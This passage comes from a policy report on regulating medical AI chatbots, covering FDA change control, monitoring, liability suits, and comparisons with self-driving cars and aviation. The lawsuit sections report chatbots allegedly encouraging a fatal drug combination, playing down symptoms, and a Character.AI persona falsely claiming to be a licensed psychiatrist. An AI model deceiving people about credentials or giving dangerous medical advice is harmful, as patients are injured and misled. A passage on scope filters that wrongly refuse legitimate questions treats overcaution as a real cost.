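The start-up has three months' notice only because its contract requires it. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate notice of changes and "version pinning", in which the supplier keeps providing the exact version the company tested. It also suggested in 2024 that companies rerun a performance test every night to catch any unannounced change by morning. In its August paper, the FDA asks which contract terms and technical controls companies should use.

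The start-up tests its whole product on 2,000 questions, first with the old model and then with the new one. The number of correct answers rises from 1,960 to 1,970. The new model corrects 25 old errors but makes 15 new ones, nine of which concern patients on blood thinners. Its answers are shorter and often leave out the early INR test. A manager who looked only at the total would miss these new errors and approve the update.

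The team adds an instruction to always mention monitoring for these patients, which corrects eight of the nine answers. It then has to rerun all 2,000 questions, because the new instruction may have made other answers worse.

It is now late March. A US maker generally needs a new 510(k) clearance if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions, so the decision will probably come after the old model is gone. The start-up would then have to take its product offline or run a version that the FDA hasn't cleared. If it has a change control plan that covers a new model, it can switch once the new model passes the agreed tests. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from recording them in the company's own quality system to getting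 permission in advance.

In April the start-up gives the new version to 5% of its doctors, and clinicians review the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the results are bad, engineers can switch these doctors back to the old model, but only until 1 June. The start-up could avoid the deadline by running a downloadable model on its own servers, though it would then have to make its own improvements.

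Everyone in this example behaved responsibly. A start-up with no notice period and no nightly test might not learn about the new model until a doctor complained or a patient had a bleed.

### Less proof before release, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before release if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which proposed this to the agency's advisers in November 2024, considers it the most important idea in the August paper. Monitoring covers the version people use, whereas a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch. The cost of that study can also bankrupt a company that has not yet sold anything. Innolitics makes its money from companies that would benefit from the change, but it is right about the limits of a premarket study.

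However, the trade moves some of the testing onto patients. If clinicians review a share s of the answers and recognise a share c of the serious errors they see, the product will make on average

1 / (s × c)

serious errors by the time they catch the first one. With 1% of answers reviewed and 80% of errors recognised, that is 125 errors. A more accurate product takes longer to make 125 errors, but it still makes them. If clinicians review every answer, the average falls to 1.25, and they can catch the error before the patient acts on it. The trade is therefore much safer if a company starts with few users and reviews everything, as Utah first required of Doctronic, than if it releases widely and samples.

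Lenz identifies a gap in the FDA's quality rules. A design change after release triggers new verification, but a product's performance can drift without a design change, so the agency may need to update the rules. She adds that the FDA has suggested a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it.

The FDA has some reason for reluctance, because withdrawing a product is slow. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A hospital that has organized its work around an AI assistant would also resist losing it.

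It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on companies to provide updates. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, thinks monitoring standards are too loose. She says vendors are responsible for keeping their products working but don't always do so. Hospitals are wary of taking over the job. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment staff.

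### The TEMPO pilot

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help people manage chronic diseases under ACCESS, a Medicare payment experiment. The FDA intends not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, for the companies it selects. Mondaq's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices* adds that companies may also ask for relief from 21 CFR Parts 50 and 56, the rules on informed consent and ethics review in device research. In return, selected companies must collect data on how their products perform and share it with the agency.

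In July, the FDA named Dexcom as the first participant (*Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, 2026). Dexcom's programme gives people with or at risk of diabetes guidance based on their glucose readings. The FDA had not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. In September, MedTech Dive named another participant, Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. Limbic is the more relevant test for medical question answering because its product holds open conversations with patients.

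ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* reports that the FDA expects to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each clinical area and will screen out devices with a potential for serious risk. The agency has not specified how much evidence a company needs to be admitted. Screening protects the participants, but it means a good result wouldn't show that monitoring is enough for a system that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital. The data will be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some patients' blood sugar or mood would have improved anyway.

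### Why harm is hard to trace to an answer

Suppose a patient on warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can take the antibiotic clarithromycin, is wrongly told that it is safe, and takes the tablets. Six days later she arrives at hospital with a bleeding stomach. The doctors find a high INR, stop the antibiotic and record a drug interaction. Nobody asks why she thought the combination was safe, and she may not mention the chatbot. Similarly, if a chatbot persuades someone to ignore chest pain and he dies of a heart attack, the death certificate will list the heart attack but not the chatbot's advice.

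Statistics won't easily reveal the pattern either. If a hospital treats an average of 20 warfarin patients a month for bleeding, the monthly count will usually vary between 12 and 29 by chance alone, so two extra patients a month because of a chatbot would not stand out.

Incident reporting was designed for products that break. US device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it has malfunctioned in a way that could cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but patients and doctors' offices don't have to. The EU and Great Britain impose similar duties on makers but set shorter deadlines.

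These duties depend on somebody suspecting the device. A wrong answer looks just like a right one, so it is harder to notice than a stopped infusion pump or a self-driving car's crash, which the car's operator may have to report. It also isn't clear that a language model has malfunctioned when it produces a plausible falsehood, since it is working as its developers built it. A report is of little use without the conversation and the exact version of the model. If a general chatbot isn't legally a device, its maker has no duty to report under device law.

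Researchers in Dresden and Oxford proposed in 2025 that AI health tools be required to let users give feedback within the product, according to Medical Device Network. This would preserve a record of the conversation, but a patient who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. Hospitals could find more of these errors by asking patients with serious drug injuries what advice they had followed, and companies could ask users a few days later what happened. Without such measures, the FDA would be giving up evidence before release and might never get the later evidence meant to replace it.

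### Malpractice and product liability

Injured patients can also go to court. In a malpractice claim, the patient must show that a professional fell below the standard of competent practice and that this caused the injury. A doctor who prescribes clarithromycin to a patient taking warfarin because an AI tool approved it will usually remain responsible, since a competent doctor would have checked. But if the patient asked a chatbot at home, there may be no professional to sue. *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (Athni, 2026) describes malpractice law as one of the fields that have failed to keep pace with such systems.

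Product liability falls on the maker instead. US law generally recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings, but a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, partly did so in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son's death. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a survey of court records by an app maker, Conway held that the Character.AI app was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The parties settled, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in October 2026, so no higher court will review that ruling.

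Her distinction is hard to apply to medical advice. The false sentence "clarithromycin is safe with warfarin" looks like an idea, as does the mistake in the mushroom encyclopedia. A chatbot's failure to ask which other drugs the patient takes looks more like a design defect. A patient's lawyer would therefore do better to challenge how the chatbot conducts conversations than to challenge the false sentence.

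FDA review can also affect these claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the strict process for the riskiest devices, blocks many claims under state law. The lighter 510(k) route that UpDoc used generally doesn't block them. If the FDA accepts less evidence before release, Congress and the courts should be slow to extend that protection to those products, because lawsuits may be one of the few remaining ways to discover their failures.

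### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Damage includes psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

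Several of the changes could help the warfarin patient. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its connection to the injury, a court can presume either one, and the company then has to rebut it. If a later update under the company's control caused the defect, the company can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it first went on sale. A start-up whose supplier replaces the model would therefore be liable for defects in the new version. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault. The supplier can be liable too, as the maker of a defective component.

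The directive still leaves a gap much like the one in Judge Conway's ruling. Under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive, holding that bad health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader was injured. A chatbot company will probably compare its answers to that column. The comparison is weak when the software has based its answer on the patient's medication list, but courts have yet to decide the question.

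Many countries are not ready. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted the position in late summer:

| Progress | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New law adopted | 3 | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland |
| First steps only | 7 | France, Ireland, Austria |
| No known public progress | 5 | Spain, Portugal, Greece |

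Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along in the second group and expected to finish in the autumn, so the first number has probably risen. Sweden will be late, because although a parliamentary committee backed its bill on 19 November, the new rules would start only on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured patient generally can't invoke the directive against a private company until the country puts it into national law.

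National laws will also differ. Companies can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a powerful defence for the maker of a language model whose errors are hard to predict, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on the presumptions.

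The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI, but *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving such rules.

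The directive does not bind Great Britain. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's older rules, under which it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets users create chatbots with invented personalities. Athni reports that one of them, "Emilie", allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania, gave a false licence number and offered to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient. The state relies on its ordinary ban on practising medicine without a licence and wants a court order to stop the conduct. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the law allows such an order without proof that anyone was injured.

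This means the state has to connect the company with the false claim, but doesn't have to show that one of Emilie's answers hurt a patient. The company replies that users created the characters and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer that they are fictional, according to News From The States. It also considers it unreasonable for users to rely on what they know to be fiction (Dechert, 2026). This defense is stronger against an injured user than against a licensing board, because the board's case concerns what the chatbot claimed to be, whether or not anybody believed it. It is harder to decide whether the company is responsible for a character that a user wrote.

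Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October, which CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) links partly to its legal troubles. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but generally not a state's action to enforce its health and safety laws. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania has since joined 40 other states and the District of Columbia in opposing the sale of users' data. The licensing theory still appears untested, since *Garcia* is the only substantive ruling in Moen's survey, which runs to 25 October.

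In May, the New York State Senate passed a narrower version of a bill on chatbots that give professional advice, the law firm Dechert reported. It said the amended version removes users' right to sue and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The bill has not become law.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, sued OpenAI in a California state court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax, a prescription sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. According to the complaint, the combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol killed him (Insurance Journal, *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the version he used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Retiring a dangerous model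 protects later users, but it may make it harder for a court to find out how that model usually answered such questions. Companies should have to keep old versions, or at least detailed test records, for as long as people can sue over them.

Scott Winters, the Florida pastor mentioned earlier, also sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor but dropped this advice in later conversations, played down his symptoms and recommended specific drugs, according to eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. He then suffered a massive blood clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT gradually moved from informing him to telling him what to do, which is the shift that worries the FDA.

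FindLaw lists his claims as product liability, unfair competition, negligent undertaking and invasion of privacy. The complaint also cites the finding that ChatGPT Health missed more than half of emergencies. That figure has a narrow basis, and it concerns a product that launched in January 2026, after his clot. His own conversations with the chatbot are much better evidence. He will still have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without it and that this would have prevented the injury.

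CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that a third plaintiff alleges ChatGPT's unlicensed advice on treating his mental health problems led to a crisis. Florida and at least six other states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. By 25 October, no court had ruled on those suits, and Moen reports that none had by then found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

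### Should developers bear the responsibility?

Vaidya reports that provider groups demand that developers bear responsibility for their devices. This demand is as reasonable for monitoring as for testing before release. The developer knows when the model changes and can compare answers across thousands of clinics, while a single hospital may see a particular error only once. But developers can't monitor their devices without hospitals' help, because the hospital knows what happened to the patient.

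State courts decide most malpractice claims under state law, and the FDA has little role in determining who pays for injuries. The agency could therefore require a company to monitor its product without relieving a doctor of liability for a bad prescription.

Doctors should also bear some liability. In the model of review described earlier, the risk to patients depends on the system's error rate, e, and the share of errors that the reviewer misses, m. The developer controls e and has some influence on m, because it decides how clearly the product shows its sources, but the doctor controls much of the rest of m. Doctors who bore no liability would have less reason to open the drug label before prescribing, while a developer that bore none could release a careless update and leave doctors to catch the errors. Shared liability gives both a reason to be careful, provided that the developer can't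 use its contracts to pass its share back to the hospital. When a patient asks a chatbot at home, no doctor reviews the answer, so the case for holding the developer responsible is strongest.

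## How the rules compare with those for self-driving cars and aircraft

Software mistakes in cars and aircraft can also kill people, but governments regulate cars and aircraft very differently. An aircraft maker must convince a regulator in advance that a fatal failure is almost impossible. In the United States, a company can put a self-driving car on the road without federal approval of how it drives, but must then report its crashes. Medical rules combine elements of both approaches.

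| | Medical answers | Self-driving cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Depends largely on what the maker says the software is for | Every road vehicle, with extra rules if the maker says the car drives itself | Every civil aircraft and the systems on board |
| Proof before release | Clearance or certification for devices, none for most chatbots | US makers certify their own cars; UK and UN rules require approval | An authority approves each design |
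| Permitted conditions | The intended use, which users can easily exceed | Roads, speeds and weather that the maker specifies | Limits in the flight manual |
| Human supervision | From a doctor's approval of each answer to none | Constant, on request or none, depending on the level of automation | Two trained pilots on an airliner |
| Incident reports | When somebody suspects a device | After certain crashes, whatever the cause | After accidents and serious incidents, plus confidential reports |
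| Who pays | Doctor, hospital or maker, often after a dispute | Driver, insurer or maker, depending on the country | On international flights, the airline first |

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in some conditions, but nobody has to take over because it can stop safely by itself. A Level 5 car, which nobody sells, would drive itself anywhere a person could.

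Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For a robotaxi, the domain might be mapped streets in Phoenix at up to 45 miles an hour, except in a dust storm. If a storm begins during a trip, the car has to stop somewhere safe. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that new United Nations rules require this. A car that relies on a "fallback user" must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

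The FDA's activity axis, which runs from neutral information to fully autonomous action, resembles the SAE scale, but it ranks what the software does, whereas the SAE levels specify who is driving and who must take over. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a patient that clarithromycin is safe with warfarin. The patient still decides whether to take the tablet, so the arrangement resembles Level 2, in which a human driver supervises the car. But the patient is less able to catch an error than a Level 2 driver, who has a licence and can see the road. The FDA is therefore right to consider treating answers to patients as riskier than the same answers to doctors.

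Automation bias is not confined to medicine, and even licensed drivers supervise automated systems imperfectly. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records of three fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or FSD, both of which require constant driver supervision, was reportedly switched on. The records don't establish that the software caused the crashes.

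A car's automation level also depends on what its maker designed it to do, so companies can avoid stricter rules by how they define a product, much as they can with intended use in device law. Tesla sells its most advanced system to car owners as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Because it is designated as supervised, the system counts as Level 2, and owners in California need no driverless permit even if the car handles a whole trip. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did act against the marketing, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to. A similar rule could cover chatbots that companies advertise for diagnosis.

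### Whether a question-answering system can have such limits

A car's sensors and maps can determine most of the conditions that matter, such as its location, its speed and whether it is raining. Medical software can check some conditions just as reliably, using ordinary code to confirm that the user is a verified doctor, that the patient is an adult, and that the medication list was updated in the past month. In UpDoc's insulin app, for example, a clinician sets the maximum dose and fixed code enforces it.

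Other limits depend on what the question means. If a tool is only for non-urgent questions about antibiotics, a filter has to recognise that "my gums won't stop bleeding since I started these" is urgent and about a different drug. The filter is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose 500 of 10,000 questions fall outside the tool's domain, and the filter blocks 90% of them but also 2% of the legitimate ones. The tool then answers 50 questions of a kind nobody tested it on and refuses 190 that it could have answered. The FDA's proposed test of whether a tool stays within scope counts both kinds of error, and is the nearest medical equivalent to checking that a car stays within its domain.

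Stopping safely is also harder for a chatbot than for a car. A car can usually pull over, but if a chatbot refuses to answer, a patient with chest pain may stay at home. For the warfarin patient, the best equivalent of pulling over is probably a referral to a pharmacist before the first tablet. This delays one dose by a few hours if a pharmacist is available, and by much longer if none is.

Stopping isn't always safe for cars either. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked traffic in San Francisco when a power cut put the traffic signals out. In July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

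A medical system can have an operational design domain if its maker chooses a narrow enough function. A chatbot that answers any medical question from anybody is equivalent to a Level 5 car. Car companies have mostly started in a few well-mapped cities and added more as they gathered evidence, whereas general chatbots have accepted any medical question from the start.

### Who decides that a car is ready

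US car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for features such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test cars and force recalls afterwards. No federal standard yet tests how well a computer drives. In this respect, a self-driving car faces less federal control before release than UpDoc's insulin app did.

NHTSA is working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). The agency expects to identify "behavioral competencies" that it can measure with objective, repeatable tests, an idea close to the FDA's. It is also removing rules written for human drivers, and in June it moved to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in fully automated vehicles (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual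 Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

Congress has considered going further. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act on 10 February. The bill would set safety standards, override state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. Two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021, never became law (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). A separate transport bill with a framework for commercial autonomous vehicles passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, but in June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether Congress would agree on broader legislation.

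California fills part of the gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Applicants must specify their cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive themselves. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether robotaxis may carry paying passengers. The department can also suspend permits quickly. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and three weeks later the department suspended the company's driverless permits, saying Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Medical regulators do not issue comparable permits for general chatbots, so they have none to suspend.

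Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the government must authorise a self-driving car before it can be used as one. The government must also set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. The FDA's suggested comparison with a median clinician is more lenient. The British scheme is not yet fully in operation. In 2025 the government aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, and to introduce permits for small pilot schemes carrying passengers in spring 2026.

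The United Nations has written its rules for self-driving cars in two forms, because countries approve cars differently. A Global Technical Regulation sets requirements that each country can put into its own law, whether the country relies on self-certification, as the United States does, or on government approval. UN Regulation No. 185 contains the same technical requirements, but countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals. A UN forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month. But Regulation No. 185 will take longer, because the legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation can't take effect before late January 2027, and it will be blocked if more than a fifth of the parties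 object.

Under the UN rules, a maker must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, test on tracks and real roads, and keep monitoring its cars after sale. Each car must record data about safety-related events. The standard of comparison is again a competent human driver.

### Crash reports and recalls

Since 2021 a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and other crashes of self-driving cars monthly, according to a 2026 notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency has asked to extend the order for three years.

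A medical device maker reports when somebody suspects that its product contributed to an injury, while a car company reports a crash because the system was on, and investigators work out the cause later. The order also covers Level 2 cars, so a company can't avoid reporting by saying the driver was in charge.

A medical version of the crash-reporting rule for self-driving cars could require companies to report any serious bleed a patient has within two weeks of asking a chatbot about a blood thinner. Most of these bleeds would have nothing to do with the chatbot's answer, just as many of the crashes that car companies report are another driver's fault. But a chatbot company usually doesn't learn about the bleed. It could if users had connected their medical records and consented to that use.

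Car reports have weaknesses too. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes how NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five in 2025. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the same revision exempted Level 2 crashes from reporting if a car needed towing but nobody was seriously hurt and no airbag went off. Companies can also keep details from the public. Under an earlier version of the order, they could withhold the software version, the narrative of the crash and whether the car was inside its operational design domain, according to Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS/ADS Technologies* (2023). The public can learn little about why a crash happened from a report that omits all three, although the regulator still gets the full version.

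Reports and complaints can reveal a fault that excellent average performance hides. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the agency began examining whether the repair had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had installed the corrected software everywhere. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. In June 2026 the company also recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might enter closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

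Some of the evidence about the school buses came from cameras on the buses, so the authorities didn't have to rely on Waymo to notice its own mistake. But nobody is watching when a chatbot still gives a patient a wrong answer that an update was meant to correct.

### Who pays after a crash

American courts handle crashes under ordinary state liability law. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in Florida. The driver had been using Autopilot and had looked away to find a dropped phone. The jury divided the blame between the driver supervising the system and the company that designed it, much as shared liability would divide it between a doctor and an AI developer.

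Britain made compensation simpler for victims with a 2018 law under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from the maker. The 2024 Act protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Similarly, airlines on international flights must pay for a passenger's death or injury up to a set limit, even if they were not at fault.

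Under a scheme in which an insurer pays first, a patient would not have to work out whether the chatbot company, the foundation model's developer or the hospital was responsible. The patient would still have the harder task of showing that the chatbot's answer caused the injury. People hit by driverless cars rarely have trouble proving what caused their injuries.

### Counting miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take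 about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

By Waymo's count, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet covers millions of miles a week, so it has almost certainly passed the target of 275 million, but that target applies only if nobody dies. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person was killed. Counting that death, which another driver caused, raises the target to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

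Waymo has more than enough data to compare injuries. Its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 expected for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The reduction was much larger for injury crashes at intersections (15, compared with an expected 404) than for rear-end injury crashes (88, compared with an expected 169).

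Peer-reviewed research on earlier data had similar results. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with human driving. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo employees wrote most of this research, but the company publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

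The comparison still has limits. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The human figures cover all drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars, so they set a lower standard than Britain's careful and competent driver. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than people driving recent models. This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to bad drivers and old cars.

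Pooling the miles driven by many software releases is a more serious problem. Suppose a new release has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles, or about two over that distance, so a release no better than a human would still have a 12% chance of having none. Waymo uses other tests to decide whether a new release is ready, then uses crash data to check that its process works. A medical company that replaces its model every few months should do the same, because part of its safety record comes from earlier models.

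### Why medicine cannot yet count in the same way

The rate of harm from a product can be estimated as

k / (n × q),

where k is the number of harmful events that people report, n is the amount of use and q is the share of such events that anyone reports. For cars, researchers know all three fairly well. Waymo counts its miles, and human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so q is about 0.68 for them and close to 1 for a robotaxi covered in sensors.

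The number of medical answers chatbots give and the share of resulting harms that get reported are both almost unknown. Suppose hospitals report 40 bleeds after bad chatbot advice about blood thinners. If the chatbot gave 10 million answers about blood thinners and hospitals reported half the bleeds, the rate is one bleed per 125,000 answers. If it gave one million and hospitals reported 1% of the bleeds, the rate is one per 250, which is 500 times higher.

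Companies could supply n fairly easily by publishing how many answers each version of their model gives on each medical subject. OpenAI already publishes how many people bring health questions to ChatGPT, but that is closer to counting passengers than miles. Only follow-up with patients can supply q. A crash happens in public within seconds of the mistake, whereas a patient whose cancer a chatbot dismissed may not find out until a year later.

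Companies can test a medical AI system more quickly and safely than a self-driving car, because testers can put 30,000 questions to a language model in a day without endangering anybody. Companies can therefore learn a great deal about wrong answers before release, but these tests don't show how many wrong answers lead to injuries.

### How regulators certify aircraft

Aviation authorities set stricter limits for failures that would do more harm. European guidance for large aircraft gives these targets, and the software standard DO-178C assigns a level of rigour to each:

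| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slight extra work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Test flights cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore build in independent backups and calculate the chance that all of them fail together. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

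Grading errors by severity would also work well in medicine. A regulator could tolerate one answer in 100 sending someone to an unnecessary appointment, but require that fewer than one in a million lead to a fatal drug combination. Testing alone could hardly prove the second figure, so a company would need a backup, such as a conventional interaction checker that screens each answer before the patient sees it. If the language model and the checker each miss a dangerous interaction once in 1,000 cases, and their errors are independent, both will miss it once in a million cases.

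That calculation is wrong if the model and the checker miss the same problems. Suppose one patient in 50 doesn't mention taking warfarin and the system never asks. Neither the model nor the checker can warn about the interaction, so the failure rate for this group as a whole is at least one in 50, which is 20,000 times the rate the company calculated.

Aviation's software levels are harder to apply to language models. At level A, developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test every decision in that code. They can do this for a program that calculates an insulin dose, but no line of code in a language model contains a rule about a drug such as clarithromycin, so they cannot trace such a rule to code.

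Aviation also shows the danger of assuming that a person will catch an error. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major", partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond within seconds. It had also made the system more powerful late in development, and key FAA certification staff did not fully understand the change. Rating a medical tool as low-risk because a doctor will check its answers relies on the same kind of assumption.

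### Accident investigation and confidential reports

After an air crash, an independent body looks for the cause. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not write aircraft rules or punish anyone. Under international rules, investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits. Investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer, as they did over the 737 MAX.

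Investigators of harm involving medical AI would need the conversation, the exact version of the model and any documents it retrieved, much as air accident investigators need the flight recorders. UN rules require self-driving cars to record data for a similar purpose. Conversations about health are far more private than engine data, so companies should store them under strict limits and release them to investigators only after serious harm. Investigations would help only when somebody has connected the harm with a chatbot, as in the case of Sam Nelson's overdose.

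Aviation regulators also learn from mistakes that hurt no one. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

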